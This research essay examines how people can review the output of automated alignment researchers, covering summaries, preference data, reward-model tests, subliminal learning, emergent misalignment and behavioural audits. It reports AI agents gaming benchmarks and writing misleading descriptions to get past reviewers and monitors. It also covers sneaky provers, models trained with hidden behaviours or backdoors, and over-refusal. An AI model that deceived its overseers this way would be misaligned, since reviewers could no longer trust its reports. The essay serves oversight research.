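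However, a high score would show only that the summary matches the research. If all 200 experiments used the same faulty test, the best possible summary would predict 200 faulty conclusions. The proposal also scores how well an agent can use the summary, and an agent might do well with something that people find unreadable. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) offers some reassurance. It trained a model to write solutions that a smaller model could check, and unexpectedly, the solutions also became easier for humans to check. If that carries over to research summaries, a fairly weak agent might be the best predictor, but compactification is still only a proposal.

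### Turning preference data into principles

A preference dataset is harder to summarize than a training method because it records which answer won but not why. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a compression problem. In constitutional AI, developers write principles and an AI model uses them to judge answers. The inverse method starts from the judgements and looks for at most n principles that let an AI judge reproduce as many of those judgements as possible.

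The procedure first shows a language model individual comparisons and asks for principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then applies every principle to every comparison and records which answer the principle favors or that it is irrelevant. The procedure keeps principles that agree with the labels more often than they disagree, and by default it discards any that apply to less than 10% of the data. An AI judge then uses the final list to label comparisons that weren't used to produce it, and the list's score is the percentage of these labels that match the original ones.

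A good score can be misleading if the judge would have chosen the same answers without the principles. To test for this, Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in a dataset of ordinary human preferences, so that the worse answer always counted as better. The judge matched 27% of the reversed labels without principles and 66% with principles extracted from just 65 comparisons. On a larger sample, the scores were 34% and 61%. The principles clearly carried information about the data, though the judge using them still failed to match a third or more of the labels.

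Scores on ordinary data are similar. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three datasets with six sets of models. The method matched 64.5% of held-out labels on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Rewriting vague principles raised the average to 65.5%.

Clifford and colleagues also found that a list of principles does not determine a decision. If one answer is more accurate and the other is shorter, someone has to decide which principle matters more. When the researchers replaced the AI judge with a simple majority vote among the same principles, the two methods agreed on only 73% of comparisons, or 78% after the rewriting. Models also interpreted individual principles differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed about which answer it favoured around 73% of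 the time, compared with 81% for the same model asked twice. A reviewer who approves a list of principles has therefore approved something less definite than it appears, and part of the score comes from preferences the judge already had.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, get better coverage by starting from the answers. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes the difference between two answers with a few features from a fixed list, here about four out of 32. A language model names each feature from examples, such as "uses emojis". Another model then applies the name to new examples, and the researchers keep the name only if the results match the feature well enough.

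Across seven datasets, these features achieved about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. This comparison is fairer than the raw percentage of matched labels because human choices are noisy and even the reward model was far from perfect. Three outside researchers examined 47 of the features and judged all of them understandable and 41 helpful. But Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, where their method would probably work less well.

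People can also steer a model by correcting such descriptions. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives a small example. About 900 participants chose between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, some participants saw what the model had inferred about them in plain language and could change it, for instance from "like" to "indifferent". Their corrections improved the model's predictions of later choices.

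The same method described AI-written answers less well. Fifteen readable dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between them, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Much of the rest may not affect which answer people prefer. But a reviewer of alignment data would mostly be looking at AI-written answers, and Wojtowicz and colleagues did not run their human experiments on those.

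### What an 80% score can hide

Suppose a future method does much better and reproduces 80% of the labels in a dataset of 10,000 comparisons. The principles favour answers that are accurate, well organised and direct. A reviewer finds nothing wrong with them. The dataset might look like this:

| Kind of comparison | Number | Labels reproduced | Labels not reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary choices that the principles cover | 7,100 | 6,600 | 500 |
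| Slips and near-ties, where the label is close to random | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| Reasonable preferences that depend on context | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Choices of a harmful answer over a refusal | 300 | 200 | 100 |

Most of the 2,000 unexplained labels are harmless. Some are noise, some reflect preferences too particular for a short list, and in some cases the judge weighed the principles differently from the people who made the choices. But in 100 of them, someone preferred help with a crime to a refusal.

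The principles did reproduce the labels in another 200 such cases. An answer that explains how to commit fraud is more direct than one that declines to, so "prefer the direct answer" correctly predicts the label, although the reviewer approved that principle with recipes and travel advice in mind. Even a set of principles that reproduced every label would not rule out such cases.

The score also gives little incentive to find them. A principle that described the harmful choices exactly could raise the score by at most 100 labels, or one percentage point. Inverse constitutional AI would discard that principle by default, because it applies to only 3% of the data.

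Something similar happened when Movva and colleagues analysed real comparisons from LMArena, a website where people vote between answers from two chatbots. The strongest preference they found was against refusals. Refusing lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the clearest cases, one model had correctly refused a harmful request, the other had often produced unsafe content, and voters mostly chose the unsafe answer. Movva and colleagues report that inverse constitutional AI missed these preferences. Refusals appeared in 16% of the comparisons, so the 10% cut-off probably doesn't explain why it missed them.

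A reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. The score rose to 46.2% after Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where the feature was strongest. The model's performance on other skills did not measurably change.

This result supports reviewing ideas, because a readable description exposed a serious problem that nobody would have found by reading votes at random. It also shows that the choice of summary matters more than its overall score. A reviewer should ask for separate summaries of the labels that the principles fail to reproduce and of the comparisons on dangerous subjects, where a few hundred labels can do disproportionate damage. She would then need to look at examples, as Movva and colleagues recommend, because a short description rarely captures everything a feature responds to.

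### Accurate descriptions with wrong explanations

A mini-paper can describe the code perfectly and still be wrong about why the method works. According to the mini-paper for the AAR's winning method on deception, the method's matched pairs of true and false statements force the model to respond to truth, because nothing else distinguishes the two statements in a pair.

A model that learns to correct false statements about capital cities hasn't necessarily learned to recognize truth. The false statements are also less familiar, because the model has seen Canberra described as Australia's capital far more often than Sydney. It could learn to correct whatever sounds unusual, which would work well on common facts but might lead it to "correct" a surprising truth. A monitor that checks the code against the paper can't catch this problem, because the code does exactly what the paper describes.

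Summaries of data have the same weakness. In one dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, mentioning environmental sustainability reduced an answer's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that this was because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. Someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that the annotators disliked environmentalism, although three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on the data might also learn to penalise the subject even where it is relevant. Findeis and colleagues warn that several different lists of principles may fit a dataset equally well, and that the annotators may not have had any of them in mind.

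The best defence of reviewing ideas is that a written explanation can be tested. If the deception method teaches a model to respond to truth, the model should accept obscure true statements and correct familiar misconceptions. If the method only teaches it to respond to familiarity, the model should do the opposite. A reviewer can propose that experiment after reading one paragraph. She could not have thought of it from a benchmark score, and might not have from the training examples either.

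It would help if mini-papers had to include a prediction that would fail if the author's explanation were wrong. The sycophancy paper already predicts that its method will carry over to new questions, but that would follow from many explanations. Since the text is frozen before training, neither the AAR nor the reviewers could adjust the prediction to fit the result.

### Summaries written to win approval

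An AAR that needs approval has a reason to write whatever gets approval. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in eight of those, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer of its proposal. One agent noted in its private reasoning that its training data planted a wrong belief in the same way as a benchmark did. It planned to vary the wording so that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern".

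None of the eight attempts reached the top three for its failure. However, the researchers found the attempts by having a monitor search the agents' full working records, including their reasoning. A reviewer who saw only the finished proposal would have had much less evidence. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

Training could make the problem worse. If developers reward agents for research that human reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* describes training a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that were easy to check and a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that looked right. Over successive rounds, the smaller checking models became harder to fool, but the sneaky model's mistakes became subtler and human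 judges got worse at spotting them.

Developers can reduce agents' incentive to maximise human approval by rewarding summaries for something else and using approval as a final check. Compactification would reward summaries that help another agent predict results, and the methods for preference data reward principles that reproduce the labels. An agent can't earn those scores with confident prose alone. It might still find ways to exploit the judge, particularly if the same company trained both, so developers would want judges from several sources.

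### Results without a short explanation

Some discoveries may work for reasons that text can't convey. In *The Legibility Problem*, an essay for Asimov Press, Matthew Carter (2026) worries that AI systems may produce science in concepts that don't correspond to human ones. He starts with chess, where grandmasters have become stronger by studying the moves of programs that no human can beat, even though they often can't fully understand why a move is good.

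Carter also discusses metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over some 70 years, although scientists still do not fully understand how it works. A regulator who demanded a complete explanation of its mechanism would have kept a useful drug from patients. But Carter's point is that metformin came out of a long chain of human experiments, from herbal medicine through animal studies to clinical trials, so people knew where the drug came from and what it did in patients.

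An alignment result could be partly legible even if nobody can explain why it works. Suppose an automated alignment researcher finds a dataset that makes models more honest, but the mechanism is unknown. A summary could say so, and could also state which models the dataset was tried on, which test scores improved, and which similar datasets failed. A reviewer can challenge any of these claims. She might approve the dataset for a small research model but refuse it for a system with access to a company's computers.

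The comparison with medicine has limits. Doctors learned about metformin by giving it to patients and watching for harm, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers cannot safely do the same with a very capable AI system, because one misaligned system could cause catastrophic harm. Evidence about effects therefore has to come from weaker models or artificial tests, and a reviewer needs some understanding of the mechanism to judge whether that evidence will carry over to the more capable system. Bowkis and colleagues also expect that some solutions for superhuman systems may depend on arguments that people cannot follow. A strict rule that humans must understand every idea would exclude those solutions even if they were correct.

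Carter does not think science should slow down to avoid this. He proposes new places to store AI-generated findings and a "translation layer", systems built to explain discoveries rather than make them. Whether such a layer could work for alignment depends partly on how much performance drops when developers ask for explanations.

### The cost of demanding legibility

The clearest measurement of how legibility affects performance comes from mathematics. "Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" (2024) found that a model trained only to get the right answer wrote solutions that were hard for people with limited time to evaluate. Training it to be easy to check as well made its solutions clearer, but it solved fewer problems. The paper calls this loss a "legibility tax", a term it credits to Jan Leike.

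*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by using one model to solve the problem and training a second to translate the solution into a form that is easier to check. The solver does not change, so its accuracy should not fall. The researchers report that legibility improved without loss of accuracy, but they judged the improvement qualitatively and have not yet tested it with human readers. They also suspect that part of the original tax arose because the model had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

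The results on preference data suggest a similar distinction. If developers replaced a reward model with the readable features that Movva and colleagues found, they would lose about a third of its improvement over guessing. Findeis and colleagues accept that a black-box reward model may be the better choice when accuracy matters most. Developers who keep the reward model and use the features only to inspect the data lose no accuracy, but the features don't describe the data completely, and the reward model may have learned something harmful from what they omit.

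Nobody has published a comparison between agents that had to write the mini-papers and agents that didn't. The requirement probably reduced performance only modestly, because it makes AARs describe their methods but allows complicated ones. Limiting AARs to simple methods would be stricter, but it might not reduce performance much either, since the complexity that AARs added did not clearly improve their scores.

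Human attention costs more than agent time. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an AAR at about $4 an hour, excluding computing power for training, and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, an hour of a person reading mini-papers costs as much as about 37 hours of an agent writing them.

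## The case for reviewing artifacts directly

The next model learns from the dataset or from the reward model's scores, not from the accompanying mini-paper, so it would learn the same things if the mini-paper were wrong or missing. A reviewer who reads only the mini-paper therefore has to trust that the artifact matches it in every way that matters.

An artifact can differ from the idea behind it even when nobody is dishonest. The sycophancy datasets that shared one published idea had opposite effects on the models trained with them. An artifact can also contain problems that its makers don't know about and so can't mention in an honest summary. For example, LMArena's voters punished correct refusals, though nobody planned for them to.

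Sometimes the summary is dishonest too. In ten of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues confirmed, the agent created training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to get it past the monitor. One agent planned to "make sure my description emphasizes" that its exercises were generic, not copies of the categories in IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. None of the ten attempts reached the top three for its failure. But a reviewer of ideas would have read the description the agent wrote to reassure her, while a reviewer of artifacts could have compared the exercises with IFEval herself.

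Reviewing artifacts also makes approval precise. A reviewer can sign off on one particular file, and the training team can check that it is using that exact file. Approval of an idea covers every dataset that fits the description, including datasets nobody has made yet.

### How much a person can read

A person can read a small dataset in full. At a minute per example, reading the 2,400 examples that repaired the early Claude Opus 4.8 would take 40 hours and cost $6,000 at the August study's rate of $150 an hour for human researchers. The roughly 300,000 preference pairs behind Tülu 3, an openly published training pipeline, would take 5,000 hours and cost $750,000. The 1.4 million comparisons behind Meta's Llama 2-Chat would take about 23,300 hours, or 11 years of full-time work, and cost $3.5 million.

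A large AI company could afford even the last of these, but it would have more trouble finding a dozen people who can judge alignment data and will do nothing else for a year. Those people would have to start again when the dataset changed.

The alternative is to read a random sample. If a share p of the dataset is bad, the probability that n random examples include at least one bad one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

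| Share of bad examples | 25 read | 500 read | 3,000 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 93% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 39% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 5% | 26% |

Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 raw examples before accepting a benchmark for the August study. That is enough to notice a fault that runs through the whole set, but it would almost certainly miss one that affects one example in a thousand. To have a 95% chance of catching the rarer fault, a reviewer would need to read 3,000 examples, which would take 50 hours. A dataset of 2,400 examples is smaller than that sample, so she might as well read all of it.

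These figures assume that she recognises every bad example she sees. If she misses half of them, reviewing 3,000 examples gives her only a 78% chance of finding at least one.

A clean sample is also limited evidence that the whole dataset is clean. If a reviewer finds no faults in 500 examples, a true fault rate of about 0.6% is still statistically plausible, which would mean 1,800 bad pairs in a dataset of 300,000. Fewer can matter, as Movva and colleagues showed by reversing 1,000 labels in the LMArena data.

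### Searching for the bad examples

Movva and colleagues could find those 1,000 comparisons because their method scores each comparison on every feature. A reviewer can use these scores to sort the dataset by a suspicious feature and read the highest-scoring comparisons first.

Suppose 300 of 300,000 pairs are bad, and sorting by the right feature puts half of them among the top 3,000, so one in 20 of those is bad. Reading 60 of the top 3,000 at random takes an hour and gives a 95% chance of finding a bad pair. Sampling at random from all 300,000 would take 50 hours to give the same chance. But the other 150 bad pairs are outside the top 3,000, and a reviewer who sorts by the wrong feature may do no better than random sampling.

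The LMArena results suggest that such searches find real problems. Three of the five features with the largest effects on votes were potentially unsafe. Movva and colleagues also note that a different method, which has language models describe the data and then clusters the descriptions, had found that many votes on the same site conflicted with safety.

Comparing two datasets can reveal a problem that neither has alone. LMArena's voters disliked refusals, while the annotators of HH-RLHF, an older dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, preferred answers that deflected unethical requests. Developers often combine preference datasets for training, and a reviewer who approved these two separately might not realise that their preferences conflict.

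Sometimes the search has to run the other way, from a bad answer to the examples that caused it. One approach uses gradients. The gradient for a piece of text is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives the direction of change that would most quickly make the model worse at predicting that text. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction. If g(x) is the gradient for a training example and g(y) the gradient for a harmful answer, then one small step on the example changes the model's loss on the answer by about

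−η × g(x) · g(y)

where η is the size of the step and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive product means that the example made the harmful answer more likely. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to models fine-tuned on insecure code, to see whether their harmful answers on other subjects can lead back to the code. Tracing should work best when a few examples are responsible. If thousands of examples each contribute a little, the ranking gives a reviewer no obvious place to start.

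Records of where data came from can shorten this work. A useful record would list the model or person that wrote each example, the instructions they were given, and the filters the example passed. If 2,400 examples come from a dozen templates and a few public datasets, a reviewer can study the templates and check the sources before she samples the examples. If someone later discovers a fault in one of the models that wrote the data, the developers can remove everything it wrote. The AAR's software should produce these records automatically, since an agent that would write a misleading description could also write a misleading record.

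### Testing reward models and classifiers

A reward model consists of billions of numbers, so reviewers can't understand it by reading it, but they can give it carefully chosen answers and look at the scores. This is still a check on the artifact, because it happens before any other model has learned from the reward model's scores.

Plain and technical answers differ in more than jargon, so comparing their scores isn't enough to show whether a reward model overvalues jargon. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each answer to add more of one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions had been rewritten, so any accidental effects of rewriting were more likely to cancel out. They did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and asked three people to choose between the versions in each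 of 100 pairs per feature.

Judgments by four reward models and three general-purpose models differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases overall. The reward models did best on lists, where their judgments differed in about 15% of cases. On jargon and vagueness, their judgments differed more than half the time.

This would have been hard to predict from reading the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data behind all four reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, which is close enough to even to look like no preference. Yet on the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Someone who reviews the dataset therefore still has to test the reward model.

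The same study tried to repair the problem by adding pairs in which the version with more of the feature counted as worse, but disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), removing a reward model's preference for long answers can push training towards flattering or overconfident ones, because reward models often rely on several superficial features that go together. A reviewer should therefore repeat all the tests after each repair, including those the reward model had already passed.

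Paired answers reveal only the preferences that somebody thought to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a model propose explanations for scores that a reward model has already given, then filters them by checking what happens when the answers change. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six suspected weaknesses in one reward model, including a preference for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on data built from these suspected weaknesses improved three reward models on two bias tests.

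An exhaustive scan makes even fewer assumptions. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies ranged from about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. "Love" scored highest with one model and "freedom" with another from the same developer.

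The bottom of the rankings was more worrying. One model scored "homosexuals" lower than almost any other token, including most fragments of computer code, and others ranked words for black people close to words for murderers. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because minority groups come up disproportionately often in the unsafe answers that annotators reject. If so, a reviewer could check each label and correctly approve the rejection of a hateful answer, and the reward model could still learn to give the group's name a low score.

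Trying every answer, as this scan does, soon becomes impractical as answers get longer. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives more than 16 billion two-token answers, so for longer ones Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method that searches for high and low scores without trying every answer. With this method, they also found lower scores for references to minority groups.

Interpretability can show how a reward model gets from an answer to a score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model whose score depends on features that a language model can describe. One feature responds to structured, analytical writing and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. But there are too many features for people to interpret by hand, so GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, and a reviewer again reads summaries.

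Reviewers can adapt these tests to classifiers. They can write pairs of questions to check that the classifier's decision changes when the only difference is the detail that makes one question forbidden, and stays the same when the only difference is language or spelling. They can also run the classifier on a large set of harmless text and read what it blocks with the most confidence. This would reveal faults like the constitutional classifiers' trouble with difficult chemistry questions.

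### What access adds to an audit

The argument for reviewing artifacts would be much stronger if auditors who can see more also find more. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested part of this in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and used further training to remove most of the models' confessions. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

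The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave it one extra tool at a time, including some from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). The most successful tool raised the rate to 58.0%. It gave the target many varied text openings to continue, without the usual chat format, and required no access to the target's internals.

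Tools that used the models' internals helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it, and had weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. One of the tools, which nudged the model's activations towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

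At least with current tools, access to weights is less useful to an AI investigator than good questions. However, none of the 13 set-ups gave the investigator the training data, and the way the researchers made the models suggests that it would have helped a lot. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated it. An auditor who read ten of those conversations at random would have a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one demonstration.

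A reviewer reading the training data would still have to recognise the flaw, and real flaws will rarely take up half a dataset. But most of the difficulty in AuditBench comes from having to reconstruct from a model's answers what was plainly visible in the data. Sheshadri and colleagues released the training data along with the models, so anyone could now compare reviewing the data with questioning the model.

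### Subliminal learning

Harmful examples can look just like harmless ones, as Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025, but all of these ways of examining a dataset assume that they look different. The researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then trained another copy of the same model on what was left. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the second model named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Models that had been made broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment through number sequences, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations.

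This is called subliminal learning, and it depends on the two models having the same starting point. A model's preferences and its habits with numbers come from the same weights, so changing one slightly affects the other. When a copy learns to imitate the altered habits, the easiest adjustments make its weights more like the teacher's, so it picks up the preference too. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this, in which one sufficiently small training step on text the teacher writes, on any subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

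Number sequences are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary English. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, many times each. An AI judge kept only paraphrases that were almost perfectly faithful, and further filters removed words connected with the animal. When the animal was the dolphin, a fresh copy of the model trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without the instruction. For eagles, the difference was 11.1 points.

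Then they had the dolphin-loving model paraphrase insults to dolphins, such as one calling them vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A careful reviewer would have wrongly concluded that this dataset could only teach a dislike of dolphins, even if she had spent more time on each example.

The effect is less dependable than these numbers suggest. Gisler and colleagues found strong transmission for only two of the five animals they tried, and no statistically significant transmission for owls. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the phenomenon as brittle. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports earlier work on number sequences that traced it to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training mostly stopped the transfer.

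Later experiments have nevertheless gone well beyond favourite animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) transmitted both a tendency to exploit loopholes in agent tasks and a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Its results also depended heavily on the exact set-up. Subliminal learning has been shown to be possible, but nobody yet knows how often it happens in real training pipelines.

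### Emergent misalignment

A reviewer looking at data that causes emergent misalignment can see that something is wrong with it but will probably underestimate how much. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) summarises later work that found the effect in different model families and sizes, even when training adjusted only a tiny set of added weights.

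A reader who knew enough about security would notice the flaws in the insecure code and expect a model trained on it to write insecure code too. No single example would lead her to expect harmful answers to questions about other things. Researchers disagree about why training on insecure code has this broader effect. One explanation in *Follow the Gradient* is that a general tendency to behave badly is a more stable solution for training to settle on than a tendency to behave badly only in code.

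It is also uncertain how bad the result is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the usual score changes substantially when a different judge grades the same answers, and that it doesn't distinguish a misaligned model from one that has only become less competent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that the damage was broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterward. A reviewer therefore needs some information about the model she is about to train that she can't get from the dataset.

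Emergent misalignment weakens the case for reading data less than subliminal learning does. The examples that cause it are bad, so a reviewer can catch them by rejecting even minor misconduct in training data, without predicting its effects. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also cites evidence that small amounts of harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and this policy would not catch that data.

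### Controlling the source and trying the data out

If a dataset's text can't reveal what it will teach, knowing which model wrote it might. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model produced the data and testing that model for undesirable traits, though they haven't tried either. One thorough audit could cover every dataset that the model writes. But the audit has to find traits that nobody has named in advance, and *AuditBench* shows how often audits fail to do this.

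Developers could also require that a model from a different family write the data. Gisler and colleagues mention experiments in which traits did pass between different base models, but the filtered text still contained associations with the trait. In such cases, reviewers could find those associations by reading and searching the text.

Such a rule would exclude most of the August methods, which trained a model on text it had written itself. When a model writes without special instructions and then trains on the result, the teacher and the student are the same model, so training should pass on little that the model doesn't already have. The risk grows when an AAR gives the model a role to play or uses a fine-tuned copy as the writer. A reviewer with limited time should probably read any role instructions before the examples.

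*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrasing the prompts in a dataset often failed to remove unwanted traits. Freezing some of the model's layers helped only partly, and freezing more of them further reduced the intended learning. A modified training procedure worked better, reducing the unwanted trait while keeping much of the intended learning.

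The most direct reply is to train a disposable copy of the model on the data and see what changes. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) do this without needing to know what to look for. They train a separate copy of the model on each of several datasets, which the same teacher model generated for different tasks, and compare the changes in the weights. The skills learned should differ between datasets, because arithmetic and conversation require different ones, but a trait that the teacher puts into all its output should appear in every copy to about the same degree.

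Suppose there are four datasets. Along the direction in weight space that corresponds to a skill, the four copies move by 7, 7, 1 and 1. Along the direction of the hidden trait, they move by 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9. The average change is 4 for the skill and 1 for the trait, so in the average the skill hides the trait. Egan and colleagues in effect divide each average by its variance, which is 9 for the skill and 0.01 for the trait. The skill's figure becomes 0.44 and the trait's becomes 100. In their full method, which handles many directions at once, the estimate is

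û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S is the matrix that records how the changes vary and covary across datasets. The researchers then exaggerate the change along û and read what the model writes. In their tests on a seven-billion-parameter model, the model started mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the same direction suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the tasks.

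So far the method has only been tested on finding animal preferences. It also always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. If every dataset from an AAR is meant to make a model more honest, all the copies will also learn honesty to a similar degree, which could mask a smaller, unwanted trait. A reviewer would do better to have the same teacher write data for unrelated tasks and run the comparison on those.

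Trial runs would have to use a copy of the model the developers intend to train, because a cheaper stand-in could miss problems. Emergent misalignment occurs in models of many sizes, so a small model might give some warning of it. But subliminal learning generally requires the student to share the teacher's starting point, so a small model from another family could train on the data without picking up a trait that the intended model would. The Opus 4.8 experiment showed that developers can afford such a trial with 2,400 examples, but each trial would cost far more with 300,000 pairs, and comparing several datasets would multiply that cost.

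## The case for judging by behaviour

A reviewer who trains a disposable copy of a model to see what a dataset teaches it is judging the model's behaviour rather than the dataset. On the behavioural view, she should have started there. Developers want the next model to be honest, and an idea or a dataset matters only because of its effect on that model. Even a careful reader can misjudge either one. The EM posterior method seemed sound but had no measurable benefit in production, and training on paraphrased insults to dolphins taught a model to like dolphins. Testing the trained models would have revealed both results, though the second only if the tests included questions about dolphins.

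Testing also scales with computing power, whereas reading takes human time. In the week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit 340 trained versions of the model in 548 conversations each, more than 186,000 in total. At five minutes per conversation, one person would need nearly eight working years to read them.

A benchmark score does not depend on how plausible an explanation sounds. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason their kind of problem is fairly safe to automate: "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". Human readers also have tastes that may not predict which ideas succeed. Wen and colleagues point out that estimating the probability that each label is correct sounds very elegant but may do worse than simply training a model on its own outputs.

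People would still have to design the evaluations. According to Wen and colleagues, the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting to this work from proposing and testing ideas. People would need to find measures that automated alignment researchers can improve without overfitting, which means learning the quirks of a test instead of the behaviour it is meant to measure. For example, a person would decide once what counts as deception, and that standard would apply to every method.

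### Building a good test

The August study by Chen and colleagues shows how much work this involves. They used a benchmark with a particular model only if the model's starting score was between 0.05 and 0.9. A model that scores above 0.9 has little left to fix, and one that scores below 0.05 may lack an ability that the benchmark requires and that alignment training wouldn't supply. Before accepting a benchmark, they also read about 25 of a model's answers to check that the scoring made sense.

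The benchmarks for each failure tested it in different ways. For jailbreaks, one disguised harmful requests by adding a string of text, another by using a role-play persona, and a third by rewording them. The agents had to raise a geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that helped with only one disguise scored zero.

Jailbreak methods developed without this variety failed to generalise, as the prompt-injection method had. Three teams of eight AARs each optimised a single jailbreak benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. But on three measures that a team had not optimised, its winning method changed the model's score by an average of less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should optimise as many benchmarks as possible, because it is hard to predict which will produce methods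 that generalise.

Secrecy matters too. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks they were optimising but never saw the questions. They didn't know which benchmark the team had held out, and the operating system blocked their access to its data.

A held-out benchmark becomes less useful once people use it to make choices. For each failure, Chen and colleagues selected from the leading methods the one with the best held-out score for further testing. That score probably slightly overstates how well the chosen method works. In the main experiments, the team treated Petri as the final test because nobody had used it to select anything. In the Opus 4.8 experiment and the week-long runs, the agents optimised Petri's scores directly, so those scores were no longer an independent check.

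Petri is harder to prepare for than a fixed benchmark because its auditor invents new situations. In the main experiments, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge, so if it overlooked a kind of misbehaviour, it could fail both to test for it and to flag it.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether better benchmark scores led to better audits. For two failures, they ranked the methods that had improved every benchmark, picked four from different points in the ranking, and ran 100 audits of each. Lower audit scores are safer:

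| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. On deception, the lowest-ranked method made the model significantly worse in the audit, although it had improved every benchmark score. The researchers acknowledge that four methods per failure are too few to show whether audit results stop improving or only improve more slowly. If they stop, an AAR that keeps searching will keep raising its benchmark scores without making the model safer.

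### Side effects

The easiest way to pass a jailbreak test is to refuse everything, so a good evaluation also has to check whether a method harms the model in other ways. In the experiment with single jailbreak benchmarks, a separate check rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the accepted ones. At worst, a model answered 6% of harmless prompts.

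The same trade-off limited the week-long runs. The best version of the 32-billion-parameter model that passed every check had a combined safety score of 21.6 out of 100. Another version scored 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests, and every version that scored between these two failed for the same reason. Chen and colleagues had set the limit on these refusals in advance. Without it, the search would have picked a model that scored more than twice as high on safety but was much less useful.

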